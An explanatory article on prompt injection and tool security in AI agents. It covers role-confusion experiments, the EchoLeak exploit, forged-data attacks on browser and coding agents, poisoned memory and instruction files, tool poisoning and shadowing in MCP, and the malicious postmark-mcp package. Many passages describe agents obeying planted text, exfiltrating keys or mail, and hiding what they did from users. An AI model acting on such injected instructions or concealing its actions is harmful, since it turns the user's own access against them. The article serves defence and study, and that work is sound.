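# Prompt injection and tool security in AI agents that read untrusted content

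## What is prompt injection, and why are AI agents exposed to it?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model. An attacker writes an instruction into material that the model is supposed to process, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows it as though the user or developer had given it. If the software can only produce text, a successful attack leads to a wrong or embarrassing answer. An AI agent can also operate tools, such as a mailbox or a payment account, so the same attack can make it send a message or spend money. The attack was named in 2022 and still has no general fix. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the company's browser and its built-in agent, likens the problem to online scams and calls it unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

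### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. At each step, according to *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the model receives a task, specifications of the available tools and the results of its earlier actions. It then generates either a reply or a request to use a tool. The model produces only text, so ordinary software around it parses the request, runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again.

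That input, the context window, is a single sequence of text. It usually opens with a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, followed by the tool descriptions and then the user's request. Each tool description contains a name, an explanation in ordinary language and a list of the arguments the tool accepts. A tool call is structured output that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The tool result is whatever the tool returns, such as the body of an email, the text of a web page or an error message.

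Suppose a user asks such an assistant to summarise unread mail. The following trace fills out a hypothetical case from OpenAI's post.

1. The context window holds the system prompt, descriptions of one tool that searches and reads mail and another that sends it, and the user's request.
2. The model generates a call to the mail-reading tool.
3. The software runs the call and appends three messages to the context window. Two are ordinary. The third comes from a stranger, and part of it addresses any assistant that handles the inbox, asking it to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address.
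4. The software calls the model again. A model that resists the attack goes on to write the summary. A model that succumbs generates a search for the tax documents, and then a call to the mail-sending tool with the stranger's address filled in.
5. The software runs those calls as well and appends their results, after which the model writes a perfectly good summary of the inbox.

The user may see only the summary. The software may also have worked as designed, because every call was well formed. Dong and colleagues distinguish the syntactic validity of a call (it fits the tool's interface) from its semantic authorisation (the operation and the data are permissible for this task and this destination). A program can check syntactic validity mechanically, but semantic authorisation depends on what the user wanted, and in a simple agent the only component that interprets that is the model that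 has just read the stranger's email.

OpenAI found a similar attack in its own testing. An automated attacker that the company had trained to find weaknesses planted an email in a test inbox, with an instruction to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation letter instead.

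### Why an order in the data can work

A language model processes tokens, which are words or fragments of words, in one stream. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) lists what the stream contains in a working product: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, the tool definitions, the output of each tool call and any retrieved documents. Developers use special tags to mark where the system prompt, the user's words or a tool's output begin and end. AI companies also train their models to give these sources different weight, so that they treat tool output as information rather than as commands. But the tags are also tokens in the same stream, and the model has to learn from training what they imply.

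In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much role tags matter inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the tags for five different roles, then trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activations which tags surrounded the text. Since the passages were the same for every role, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then took messages that real people had typed to chatbots and put them inside tool tags, where an injected command would appear. Despite the tool tags, the classifier gave these messages an average probability of 76–88% of being user text across four open models, and the score for tool output never passed 20%. User scores were a little higher inside user tags, so the tags had some effect, but the way the text sounded had a much larger one.

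A second experiment linked this to the agent's behaviour. The researchers wrote 212 different wrappers for one fixed command to upload a secret file. They planted the wrapped commands in web pages and ran 1,000 attempts against an agent asked to summarise the page. The agent obeyed 2% of the time when the classifier rated the command least like user text, and 70% of the time when it rated the command most like user text. The wrappers at the top of the ranking all merely stated that the text came from the user.

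These percentages are useful as evidence about how injection works, but they don't show how often attacks succeed against the largest current systems, because the researchers varied the wrappers on purpose and ran the classifiers only on models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. Most of the models in the study ignored nearly every plainly worded injected command. Ye and colleagues think this was because the models had memorised what common attacks look like, not because they could tell tool output from user text. When the researchers added fake reasoning in the style of the target model's own reasoning, the same commands succeeded in 56–70% of attempts. In a related test on harmful chat requests, rephrasing the fake reasoning in a neutral style cut success from 61% to 10%. That is hard to explain if the models were tracking where the text came from, since neither its source nor its argument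 had changed.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The people who found the attack in 2022 typed it into the model themselves. Rijo dates the first private report to 3 May of that year, when the company Preamble disclosed the problem to OpenAI under the name "command injection". The data scientist Riley Goodside demonstrated it publicly in September. He asked GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence was an instruction to ignore the request and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt, and did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks. The next day, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) gave the attack its present name and explained that it was a practical concern because developers were already building products by appending users' text to a prewritten prompt. Within days,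 members of the public had taken over a recruitment startup's Twitter bot and made it threaten the president.

In all of these cases the attacker gave the text straight to the application, which is direct injection. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect injection, in which the attacker leaves instructions where a model will later retrieve them while working for someone else. They built a mock assistant on GPT-4 with tools for search, email, an address book and a memory. One poisoned email made the assistant look up the user's contacts and forward the injection to them, like a computer worm. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, by hiding instructions in parts of a web page that a human visitor does not see. Bing's filters blocked some instructions when a user typed them but let them through when they came from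 a web page. These demonstrations give no success rate, but they show that a user could become a victim just by asking a question about a web page.

Jailbreaking is a different attack that is often called prompt injection. A jailbreaker tries to get a model to break its own safety rules, for instance by persuading a chatbot to explain how to make a drug. Willison (2024) objected to people using the two terms interchangeably, and maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* records his test that an attack is prompt injection only if the application joins trusted text to untrusted text. But Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that two standard references, the OWASP list of the top risks in language-model applications and the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The distinction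 is useful for agents because a jailbreaker is a user working against the provider's rules, whereas an indirect injection targets the user by getting the agent to misuse the user's own access.

### The confused deputy

Hardy's computer security paper *The Confused Deputy* (1988) described that last situation long before language models. It told a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, kept usage statistics in a system directory, and the operating system let it write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the request and the compiler overwrote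 the billing records.

According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the permission of whoever was running it, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given file. He proposed using a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for the destination file, and someone with no rights to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give.

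The mail assistant fits the pattern well. It holds the user's authority over the mailbox, and a stranger without that authority supplies the address to send the documents to. The agent's position is worse in one respect. Tymshare's compiler was supposed to take file names from the person running it, but nobody meant the mail assistant to take requests from people who write to the user, and the developer may well have told it so in the system prompt.

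### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison took the name from SQL injection, an attack on databases that was already more than twenty years old. SQL is a language for querying databases. A careless website builds a query by pasting a visitor's input, such as a username, into a command. An attacker types a "username" that contains a closing quotation mark followed by a second command, such as one that deletes the table of users, and the database runs both. The standard protection is the parameterised query. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the username and sends the username separately, so the database can only treat what the visitor typed as a value.

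In 2022 Willison hoped for the same separation in language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader soon told him that one GPT-3 model already had separate fields for the two, and that it still followed instructions placed in the data field. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), he admitted that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he had added a note to his first post saying that the two-slot solution looked extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, on the architectures of the time.

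The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) went further and advised against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. In a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C grants that the two look alike, since in both of them data ends up running as an instruction. But he objects that the comparison leads security engineers to assume a proper fix exists and they need only apply it. A database engine handles commands and values differently, and a parameterised query enforces that difference. A language model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. Filters, training and special markings are all attempts to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, so he argues that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

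Taken literally, the claim that a model makes no distinction at all is slightly too strong. Ye and colleagues built classifiers that could detect the tags in a model's activations, and training can make a model more likely to respect them. But David C's conclusion depends on whether anything guarantees the boundary, and he seems to be right that nothing does in current models. A parameterised query keeps an attacker's input separate from the command whatever the input contains, whereas a trained model respects the boundary for some wordings and not others, and an attacker can keep trying new ones. Ye and colleagues consider it an open research question how to train or design models with a clean internal separation of roles, so "never" may be too pessimistic for some future architecture.

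David C proposes instead treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy could repair his compiler, but in the NCSC's view nobody can repair a model in the same sense. Developers should therefore assume that it will sometimes obey the wrong party, and use ordinary deterministic software to limit what it can do when that happens. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong component for it. He also worries that the history of SQL injection could repeat itself. Those attacks peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases but before most had protected themselves, and it took a decade of breaches before defaults became safer. Companies are now building language models into most applications at a similar pace.

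### How agents get their tools

Many agents now get tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI applications to tools and data. *Architecture*, part of the original MCP specification, divides the work among hosts, clients and servers. The host is the AI application that the user runs, and it creates clients inside itself to connect to servers. Each server offers a particular service. It may be a program on the user's own machine, with access to local files or a database, or a remote service that someone else operates. Each client communicates with exactly one server and, according to the specification, maintains the security boundaries between servers.

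The July 2026 revision, Model Context Protocol (2026), includes a discovery request that lets a client check up front what a server supports. A server that offers tools also supplies descriptions of them, which the host passes to the model so that it can choose among the tools. The clients keep the connections to different servers separate, but this is of limited help if the host puts descriptions and results from several servers into one context window, because the model then reads them all together.

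Hostile text can therefore reach an agent through MCP in two ways. Whoever runs a server can make a tool malicious by writing instructions for the model into its description. Or a mail server that works exactly as described can deliver a hostile message from a stranger. Inspecting the mail server's code and description would not reveal this second attack, because it is in the message.

### A consumer agent in December 2026

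Agents with this combination of abilities are now a mass-market product. OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents inside ChatGPT, in September 2026 for its more expensive plans. They have since become available to subscribers who pay $20 a month, as Forlini (2026) reported on 2 December in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Depending on the accounts a user connects, a Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases, and it can start these tasks without a new request. According to iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers*, more than 10,000 plugins are available, including Gmail and Google Drive, and ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers.

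Web pages and incoming mail are tool results that outsiders can write, while sending messages and buying things are tool calls that can do damage. OpenAI's safeguards mostly concern those tool calls. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reports that a Dot has built-in rules about when to ask for approval, that users can add their own rules, and that the Dot can sign in to websites without exposing saved passwords to the model. When it does background research on its own initiative, its tools are read-only, so it cannot send messages or change anything in the user's apps. Answering an email or ordering groceries requires both reading and acting, so that restriction can't apply to those tasks. OpenAI also plans to give Dots email addresses so that they can arrange meetings over email. Unless the company restricts who can write to those addresses, anyone who learns one will be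 able to send text directly to the model.

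## How does hostile text become a harmful action?

A typical attack on an agent has five stages. The attacker places hostile text, waits for an agent to read it, redirects the agent's next tool call, uses that call to reach data or money, and hides the result from the user. An attacker who needs only one payment can skip the last stage, but hiding matters a lot to someone who wants to keep reading a company's mail.

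### The five stages

Placing hostile text can be very cheap because many services accept text from strangers. Vissers and Van hamme (2026) report in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* that the security company Blue41 attacked the AI assistant of the digital bank Bunq for €0.02. The testers sent that sum to a customer account and wrote the hostile text in the transfer's description field. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant would fetch the description along with the other records, and the hostile text could turn its answer into a personalised phishing message inside the bank's own app.

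Once the text is in the context window, the attacker needs the model to generate the wrong tool call, or the correct one with a wrong argument. As with the mail assistant, the agent already has the user's access, so the attacker doesn't have to break into anything else.

The user often sees only the agent's final reply. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) found that this reply tends to describe whatever the agent did last. If the agent carries out the injected task and then returns to the user's request, the reply will probably cover only the request.

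### What the text looks like

The most direct attacks openly order the model to do something. Others resemble a system notice or an urgent note from the user. More technical attacks imitate the markers that separate turns in a conversation, so that the tool result seems to end and a new user message seems to begin. All of these attacks exploit models' tendency to judge who is speaking largely by how the text sounds, which Ye and colleagues measured.

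On the web, attackers often make the text invisible to people. A page's code can hold comments that browsers never display, letters one pixel high, paragraphs that the styling hides, labels meant for screen readers, and metadata. An agent that reads the raw code takes in all of it. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes browser agents whose page-reading tool removes invisible content before passing the page to the model. An attacker targeting those agents has to use text that people can also see, for instance in a product review.

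Text can also pass as an ordinary message from one person to another. That was how the best-documented attack on a commercial product began.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's material, including mail, files and Teams chats. Outsiders can't use it, but they can email an employee. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that one email was enough to extract confidential data without the employee clicking on anything. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how they did it. The public register of software flaws lists the vulnerability as CVE-2025-32711.

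The email first had to get past classifiers that Microsoft used to block prompt injections before they reached the model. The researchers phrased their instructions as if they were meant for the recipient and never mentioned an AI or an assistant, and the classifiers let the email through.

Copilot then had to retrieve the email. The researchers didn't know how Copilot's search worked, so they assumed that it split long documents into pieces and picked those closest in meaning to the question. They wrote a long email with many sections. Each section was titled as a guide to a common office topic, such as onboarding or leave of absence, and contained the same instructions. When an employee asked about one of those topics, Copilot could retrieve a section of the email and place it in the context window with the company's internal documents.

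The instructions were to take the most sensitive information in the context and put it into a web address. This can send data out because an address can carry extra values after the name of the page, and the server that receives the request can log the whole address. If the server belongs to the attacker, the request itself delivers the secret, whatever the server sends back. Any tool that can fetch an arbitrary address can therefore send data out, even if its developer thinks of it as read-only. Willison (2025) wrote that he had seen attacks of this type in a dozen different products.

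Microsoft had anticipated this and made Copilot remove links to outside sites from its replies, but Copilot detected only links written in the usual way. Markdown, the formatting language Copilot used, also lets a writer put a link's visible label in one place and its address in another. Copilot did not remove links written this way, so the researchers now had an attack that needed one click.

The attack avoided the need for a click by using an image. A browser fetches images automatically when it displays a page, so an image address can carry data just as a link can. Copilot's page allowed the browser to load images only from a list of approved sites. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, but Microsoft Teams was, and Teams had an address that would fetch other addresses on request. So the browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server with the secret in the address.

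Copilot normally cites the material it has used, which would have exposed the email. The researchers therefore wrote in the email that, for compliance reasons, the "recipient" must never refer to it, and Copilot did not cite the email.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finalised its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and fixed it without customers having to install anything. Microsoft told Aim Labs that no customers were affected, and a later case study, *EchoLeak* (2025), also records no exploitation outside the researchers' tests.

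The gap in the link filter and the route through Teams were ordinary software mistakes that a company can fix permanently. Closing the Teams route alone would have stopped the automatic version of the attack but left the link for an employee to click. Removing every form of outside link and image would have stopped both versions. After either repair, a stranger's email could still determine what the model did with confidential files, and Ravia argues that other assistants built on the same design have the same problem.

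### Agent data injection

The EchoLeak email contained well-disguised instructions, but Choi and colleagues describe an attack that needs none, called agent data injection. The attacker forges a fact that the agent relies on, such as a message's sender or a button's identifier. The agent keeps doing what the user asked, but with false information.

Choi and colleagues divide the data an agent reads into trusted data, $D_T$, which the tool itself generates, and untrusted data, $D_U$, which outsiders can write. In an email, the sender's address is trusted and the body is untrusted. The attacker can only add text, $D_A$, to the untrusted part. With $I$ for the instructions and $\|$ for "with this text embedded in it", the attack succeeds when

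$$\mathrm{LLM}(I, (D_T,\; D_U \| D_A)) \approx \mathrm{LLM}(I, (D_T \| D_A,\; D_U)).$$

The model behaves almost as if the tool had verified the attacker's text. A conventional injection would have put $D_A$ in $I$ instead.

Tools return data in formats that use quotation marks, brackets or line breaks to show where one item ends and the next begins. An attacker can write an email whose body imitates the end of that email and the start of another, apparently from a colleague. The tool marks any quotation marks in the body as plain text, which programmers call escaping, so a conventional program would still treat the forgery as part of the original email. The model often reads the escaped marks as structure anyway. On GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, forgeries with escaped quotation marks succeeded in 41.8% of tests. Forgeries that used dollar signs instead, which no parser would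 accept, succeeded in 38.8%. The comparison with SQL injection is misleading here too, because an attack on a database has to get the punctuation exactly right.

Choi and colleagues demonstrated the attack on three web-browsing agents: Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. Claude in Chrome, for example, gives the model a summary of the page in which every element is numbered, and the model selects an element to click by giving its number. The numbers count upwards, so an attacker can predict them. The researchers wrote a product review containing a fake "Read More" button labelled with the number of the real "Buy Now" button. When a user asked for a summary of the reviews, the model tried to open the rest of that review, and the agent bought the product. The same attack failed against OpenAI's Atlas browser, which gives elements random identifiers.

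Two other versions of the attack worked against the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In one, a user asks the agent to fix an error by applying whatever the project's maintainer recommended in a discussion on GitHub, where many software projects keep their code. Specifying the maintainer is a sensible precaution, because anyone can post there. The attacker posts a comment containing a forged second comment, with a maintainer's name and role, that recommends a command. The agent runs the command on the user's machine.

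In the other version, the attacker forges the agent's own history. The user asks the agent to review a proposed code change and merge it if it is safe. In the description of the change, the attacker includes a fake record of the agent fetching the code and receiving something harmless. The model acts as if it had already read the code, finds nothing wrong with the harmless version, and merges the real one without reading it. All three coding agents asked for the user's approval before merging, but the reasons they displayed were based on the forged record.

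A filter that searches for commands has little to detect in these attacks. Choi and colleagues ran 108 of them against Llama Prompt Guard 2, a classifier trained to detect injections. It caught none, though it caught 326 of 935 conventional injections. They also tested a model that checks whether the agent's actions match the user's request. It allowed 94 of the 108, which makes sense because the actions did match. It referred the other 14 to a human, but gave the right reason for only one. Better training in telling instructions from data wouldn't obviously help either, because a model that treats an entire tool result as information, as intended, can still accept false information as true.

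With no added defence, 49.1% of the forgeries succeeded against an agent running GPT-5.2, compared with 0.2% of the conventional injections. That comparison probably exaggerates the gap, since the conventional attacks came from an existing public benchmark and the forgeries were new. The models are also about a year old. But the demonstrations were on real products, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the reports.

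The ordinary software around a model can fail in a similar way. Anthropic's Chrome extension waits for the user to click before it starts any of nine built-in tasks, but Manifold Security found that the extension never checked whether the click was real (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). Another extension could fake a click and have Claude read the user's mail.

### Attacks that persist and attacks that spread

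An injection normally lasts only as long as the text stays in the context window. But many agents have a memory, a store of notes that the software adds to the context window in later sessions. If an attacker gets an agent to save a hostile note, the text can return days later in an unrelated conversation. Deleting the original email won't remove the saved note, and the model will find it among its own notes. Constantin lists poisoned memory among four attacks that different research teams published within about ten days in July 2026.

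An instruction file has much the same effect as a memory. Coding agents look for a file called AGENTS.md, where developers leave standing instructions. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the company Forever Security found a hostile AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder. It looked like engineering notes, but it directed the agent to install a malicious package and send out session tokens, which can let a thief into accounts without a password. An agent started in that folder could pick up the instructions again for as long as the file remained. The researchers stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage, then reproduced it on Codex and Claude Code. They suspect that a compromised website made the browser save the file, but could not confirm it.

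Injections can also pass from one agent to another, as in the email worm that Greshake and colleagues built in 2023. In a real attack on 4 May 2026, the attacker used Grok, the chatbot on X, to send an order to Bankrbot, a bot that trades cryptocurrency on instructions posted there. Bankr, the service behind the bot, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and Grok's account had one. According to Belkin, in *The risks related to AI Agent Wallets*, the attacker first gave the wallet a digital token that allowed it to make transfers, then sent Grok a message in Morse code. Grok decoded the message and posted the result publicly, and Bankrbot mistook the post for an authenticated order from the wallet's owner.

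Bankrbot transferred 3 billion DRB tokens, worth $150,000 to $200,000 according to OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). Decoding Morse code is harmless, and Grok produced only a line of text. The damage came from connecting that text to a second agent that could spend money. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that a Bankr developer later said 80% of the funds had come back.

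### What researchers have found on the open web

Researchers developed most of the attacks above. To find out what other people were attempting, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive with monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. It looked for well-known injection phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and had people review the results. Most of the raw matches were articles about prompt injection. Such articles sometimes include real instructions to AI agents as a precaution. For example, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, put a notice in its report telling agents not to follow the examples.

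Many of the real injections were pranks, such as hidden text that tells an assistant to change its tone. Other site owners wanted AI summaries to add context or to promote their business over competitors. Some wanted to keep agents away, and one tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading. Google found a small number of attempts to steal data and several to delete files on the user's machine, and judged nearly all of them crude experiments. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no absolute number, so the rise could be from a very small base.

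In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani analyses ten examples that the security company Forcepoint published from live sites. Two were meant to get money, one through a $5,000 PayPal transfer and the other through a donation link. One was meant to delete files, one to obtain a secret key, and one to send the agent to a site's administration page. Two were meant to make the model refuse to answer, and the other three to change what it wrote or where it sent readers. Nine of the ten were hidden from visitors.

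In the post, Sewani describes these as weaponised attacks in which "a real-world action executes", but presents evidence only of text on pages and identifies no agent that obeyed and no victim. Several of the ten look more like jokes. One is a request for a poem about corn, another is an instruction to insert the word "cows" repeatedly, and the one meant to obtain a secret key also mentions a "flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking competition.

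Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* points out that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Sewani thinks that templates shared between sites suggest organised tooling. Both teams could easily have missed such a campaign, because they searched for stock phrases such as an order to ignore previous instructions. The EchoLeak email avoided any mention of AI, and a forged button contains no order at all, so neither search was likely to detect the techniques that work best. Google's scan also left out most social media, where the Grok attack took place, and no scan of public pages can cover private email.

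### Confirmed losses

Grok's wallet is one confirmed loss. Another case came in February 2026 and involved Cline, a popular open-source coding assistant. In December 2025 its maintainers had set up a Claude-based agent to sort problem reports on GitHub and given it broad privileges. Khan explains in *Clinejection* that until 9 February anyone with a GitHub account could file a report containing an injection and use the agent to get into Cline's release process. An attacker could then tamper with files that the automated workflows shared and steal the credentials for publishing new versions.

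Khan was a researcher testing the flaw. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an investigation of the incident, reports that someone else noticed Khan's test before Khan had published anything, then used the method in a real attack. On 17 February an intruder used a stolen credential to publish a new version of Cline, as The Hacker News (2026) reported from the maintainers' advisory. Fixing the sorting agent had evidently not been enough, because a stolen credential still worked eight days later.

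The altered version installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the computer of anyone who updated. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads in eight hours. The number of machines may be lower, since one machine can download a package more than once. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, but the intruder could have shipped something far worse the same way.

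Criminals seem to be taking more interest in prompt injection. In July 2026 the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. The same month, Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* described injection tools for sale on closed criminal forums and plans to hide injections in calendar invitations. Some of the tools are sold by subscription, as Tarre (2026) reports in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*. The advertisements don't prove that the tools work, and neither finding identifies a victim.

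Hostile text doesn't always come from a criminal, or even from an outsider. In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The company had been using these prompts to counter abuse of its service.

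## How can a tool itself attack the agent?

An attacker who writes a tool has an easier job than the attackers in the previous section, who mostly had to leave text somewhere and wait for an agent to read it. Once a user installs the tool, its description normally sits in the context window whether or not the agent ever calls the tool. The model is also supposed to act on descriptions, because they tell it how to use tools. Developers therefore can't train it to treat a description as mere information, as they can with an email.

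Many tools also come with code. The host application starts a local MCP server by running a command from its configuration. In April 2026, researchers at OX Security reported that software built on Anthropic's MCP code would run any operating-system command entered there, even one that failed to start a server. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, Anthropic did not consider this a vulnerability because the user has to approve the change to the configuration. That seems a fair answer for someone setting up their own laptop, but less convincing for online services that let customers enter the command. OX says it ran commands on six companies' official services this way.

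Adding a local MCP server means installing a program and letting its author write part of the model's input, and an attacker can abuse either one.

### Instructions in a tool description

The term "tool poisoning" comes from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), which demonstrated the attack on Cursor, a coding agent. The researchers wrote an MCP tool that adds two numbers and also takes a text argument called a side note. The tool's description began with an ordinary line about addition, followed by instructions for the model to read two files before using the tool and copy their contents into the side note. One file was Cursor's list of MCP servers, which often contains passwords for other services. The other was the user's private SSH key, which can let whoever holds it log in to other computers.

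The description also included instructions not to mention the files and to talk at length about the mathematics of addition. When the user asked for a sum, Cursor's agent read both files and called the tool with their contents in the side note, sending them to the server's operator.

Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog showed a simplified version of it, and even the expanded view left out the key. The user had never seen the full description either, since many applications show only a short summary. Reading the program would not have helped much unless the reader also read the description, because the function only returned the sum of two numbers.

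A second demonstration used two servers. One was trustworthy and offered a tool for sending email. The other offered the adding tool again, but its description now claimed that, for technical reasons, the email tool had to send every message to one particular address. When the user asked the agent to email someone, the agent sent the message to the attacker's address instead, without ever calling the adding tool. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing.

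Shadowing works because the model reads the tool descriptions from all servers together, so one tool's description can change how the model uses another. This makes tools harder to review, since a tool with no access to email can still redirect messages. The session log would show one call to the legitimate email tool, with the wrong recipient.

### How reliably models obey a poisoned description

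Invariant Labs showed that the attack was possible on one application but gave no success rate. Later researchers built larger tests, including MCPTox, a benchmark that puts poisoned descriptions on real MCP servers. MCPTox breaks an effective poisoned description into a condition that triggers the attack, a malicious action and a plausible reason for the action. Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Log-To-Leak*, built on that structure to study an attack that doesn't interfere with the user's task but adds one extra step at the end.

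In their set-up, the user has enabled the attacker's server next to an honest one, such as GitHub's. A description on the attacker's server tells the agent to finish its work and then call a logging tool, which also belongs to the attacker. If $t^{(1)}, \ldots, t^{(k)}$ are the legitimate tool calls and $r$ is the reply to the user, the attack changes

$$\langle t^{(1)}, \ldots, t^{(k)}, r \rangle \quad \text{into} \quad \langle t^{(1)}, \ldots, t^{(k)}, t_{\log}, r \rangle.$$

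The extra call $t_{\log}$ contains the user's request, the honest server's name, that server's response and the agent's planned reply. An attempt counts as successful only if the logging call immediately follows the last legitimate call.

The researchers ran 555 requests across five MCP servers with four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B). In 18 of the 20 model-server pairs, the model could operate the server's tools. Across those 18 pairs, the attack's success rate ranged from 63% to 100%, and it was at least 80% in 15 of them. When a logging call went through, 77–96% of its fields were accurate on average. In 16 pairs, the share of user tasks completed changed by less than seven percentage points, so most users would have had little reason to suspect anything. The exception was GPT-5, whose completion rate fell under attack by 21.5 points on GitHub and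 18.4 points on Mapbox, a mapping service.

The remaining two pairs have an attack success rate of 0%, but this isn't evidence that GPT-5 resisted the attacks. It was producing badly formed tool calls and also completed 0% of the users' tasks.

Wording mattered a lot for GPT-4o. On GitHub tasks, simply directing it to use the logging tool worked 12% of the time at best. The full template also specified when to make the call, gave a reason such as compliance, and said that the step was mandatory. Its best version worked 67% of the time. The template wasn't needed for Claude Sonnet 4, where a looser injection succeeded in about 99% of attempts on the same server.

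These rates are probably high partly because an honest company might also put a request to log each task for compliance in a tool description. One detector that Hu and colleagues tried ran into this problem, flagging 91 of 100 poisoned descriptions but also 86% of the harmless ones. Another passed all 100 poisoned descriptions as safe.

The results cover only four models, which date from 2024 and 2025. The attack also depends on the host letting the agent call the logging tool without separate approval. Requiring approval would give the user a chance to notice the attack. The researchers reproduced it in two real applications, Cursor with GPT-5.1 and Claude Desktop with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but didn't measure how often it worked there.

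### postmark-mcp

The best-known malicious MCP server did not need to fool a model. Postmark, an email service for businesses, had written an MCP server that let AI assistants send mail through its service. The code was public on GitHub, but Postmark says it had never published the server on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, so the name was free. On 15 September 2025, a developer with no connection to the company uploaded a package there called postmark-mcp, according to The Hacker News (2025). Lookalike packages often rely on a misspelling, but this one used the real server's exact name.

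The security company Koi, which discovered the attack, reports that the developer had copied Postmark's own code and that the first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line, line 231, which sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an address at a domain the developer controlled. The copies would have included whatever the assistant was sending, such as password resets and invoices. Recipients can't see a blind copy, but the extra address appeared in the sender's mail logs.

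Koi's monitoring software flagged the package because its behaviour had changed between versions, and the company's researchers then read the code. Snyk then published an advisory, *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025), on 26 September. The developer didn't answer Koi's questions and deleted the package from npm, but this didn't remove the copies people had already installed.

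Koi guessed that about 300 organisations were affected and that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day were leaking. Those numbers look too high. They are based on 1,500 downloads a week, whereas The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total. Some of those were probably automated, since Aikido, another security company, finds that mirrors and security scanners typically download a new npm package 60 to 100 times on its first day. Koi also says the tool had earned its users' trust over months, but the malicious version is dated two days after the first upload.

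The tool's own code was malicious, so even if the agent chose the right tool and filled in the right recipient, the tool would still send a copy to the thief. Better training against prompt injection would not have helped, because the model's input contained no hostile text.

Checking that a package comes from the real publisher would have stopped postmark-mcp, but it doesn't help when official releases are compromised. According to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026), someone got a credential stealer into two releases of Microsoft's official Python framework for building agents in November 2026.

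### Changes after approval

Five months before the postmark-mcp incident, Invariant Labs warned that a server could behave well until the user approved it and then change its tool descriptions, which security researchers call a rug pull. The company suggested pinning, in which the host accepts only one fixed version of a server and checks a hash, a short fingerprint of the contents, to confirm nothing has changed. Pinning postmark-mcp at version 1.0.15 would have kept out the bad line.

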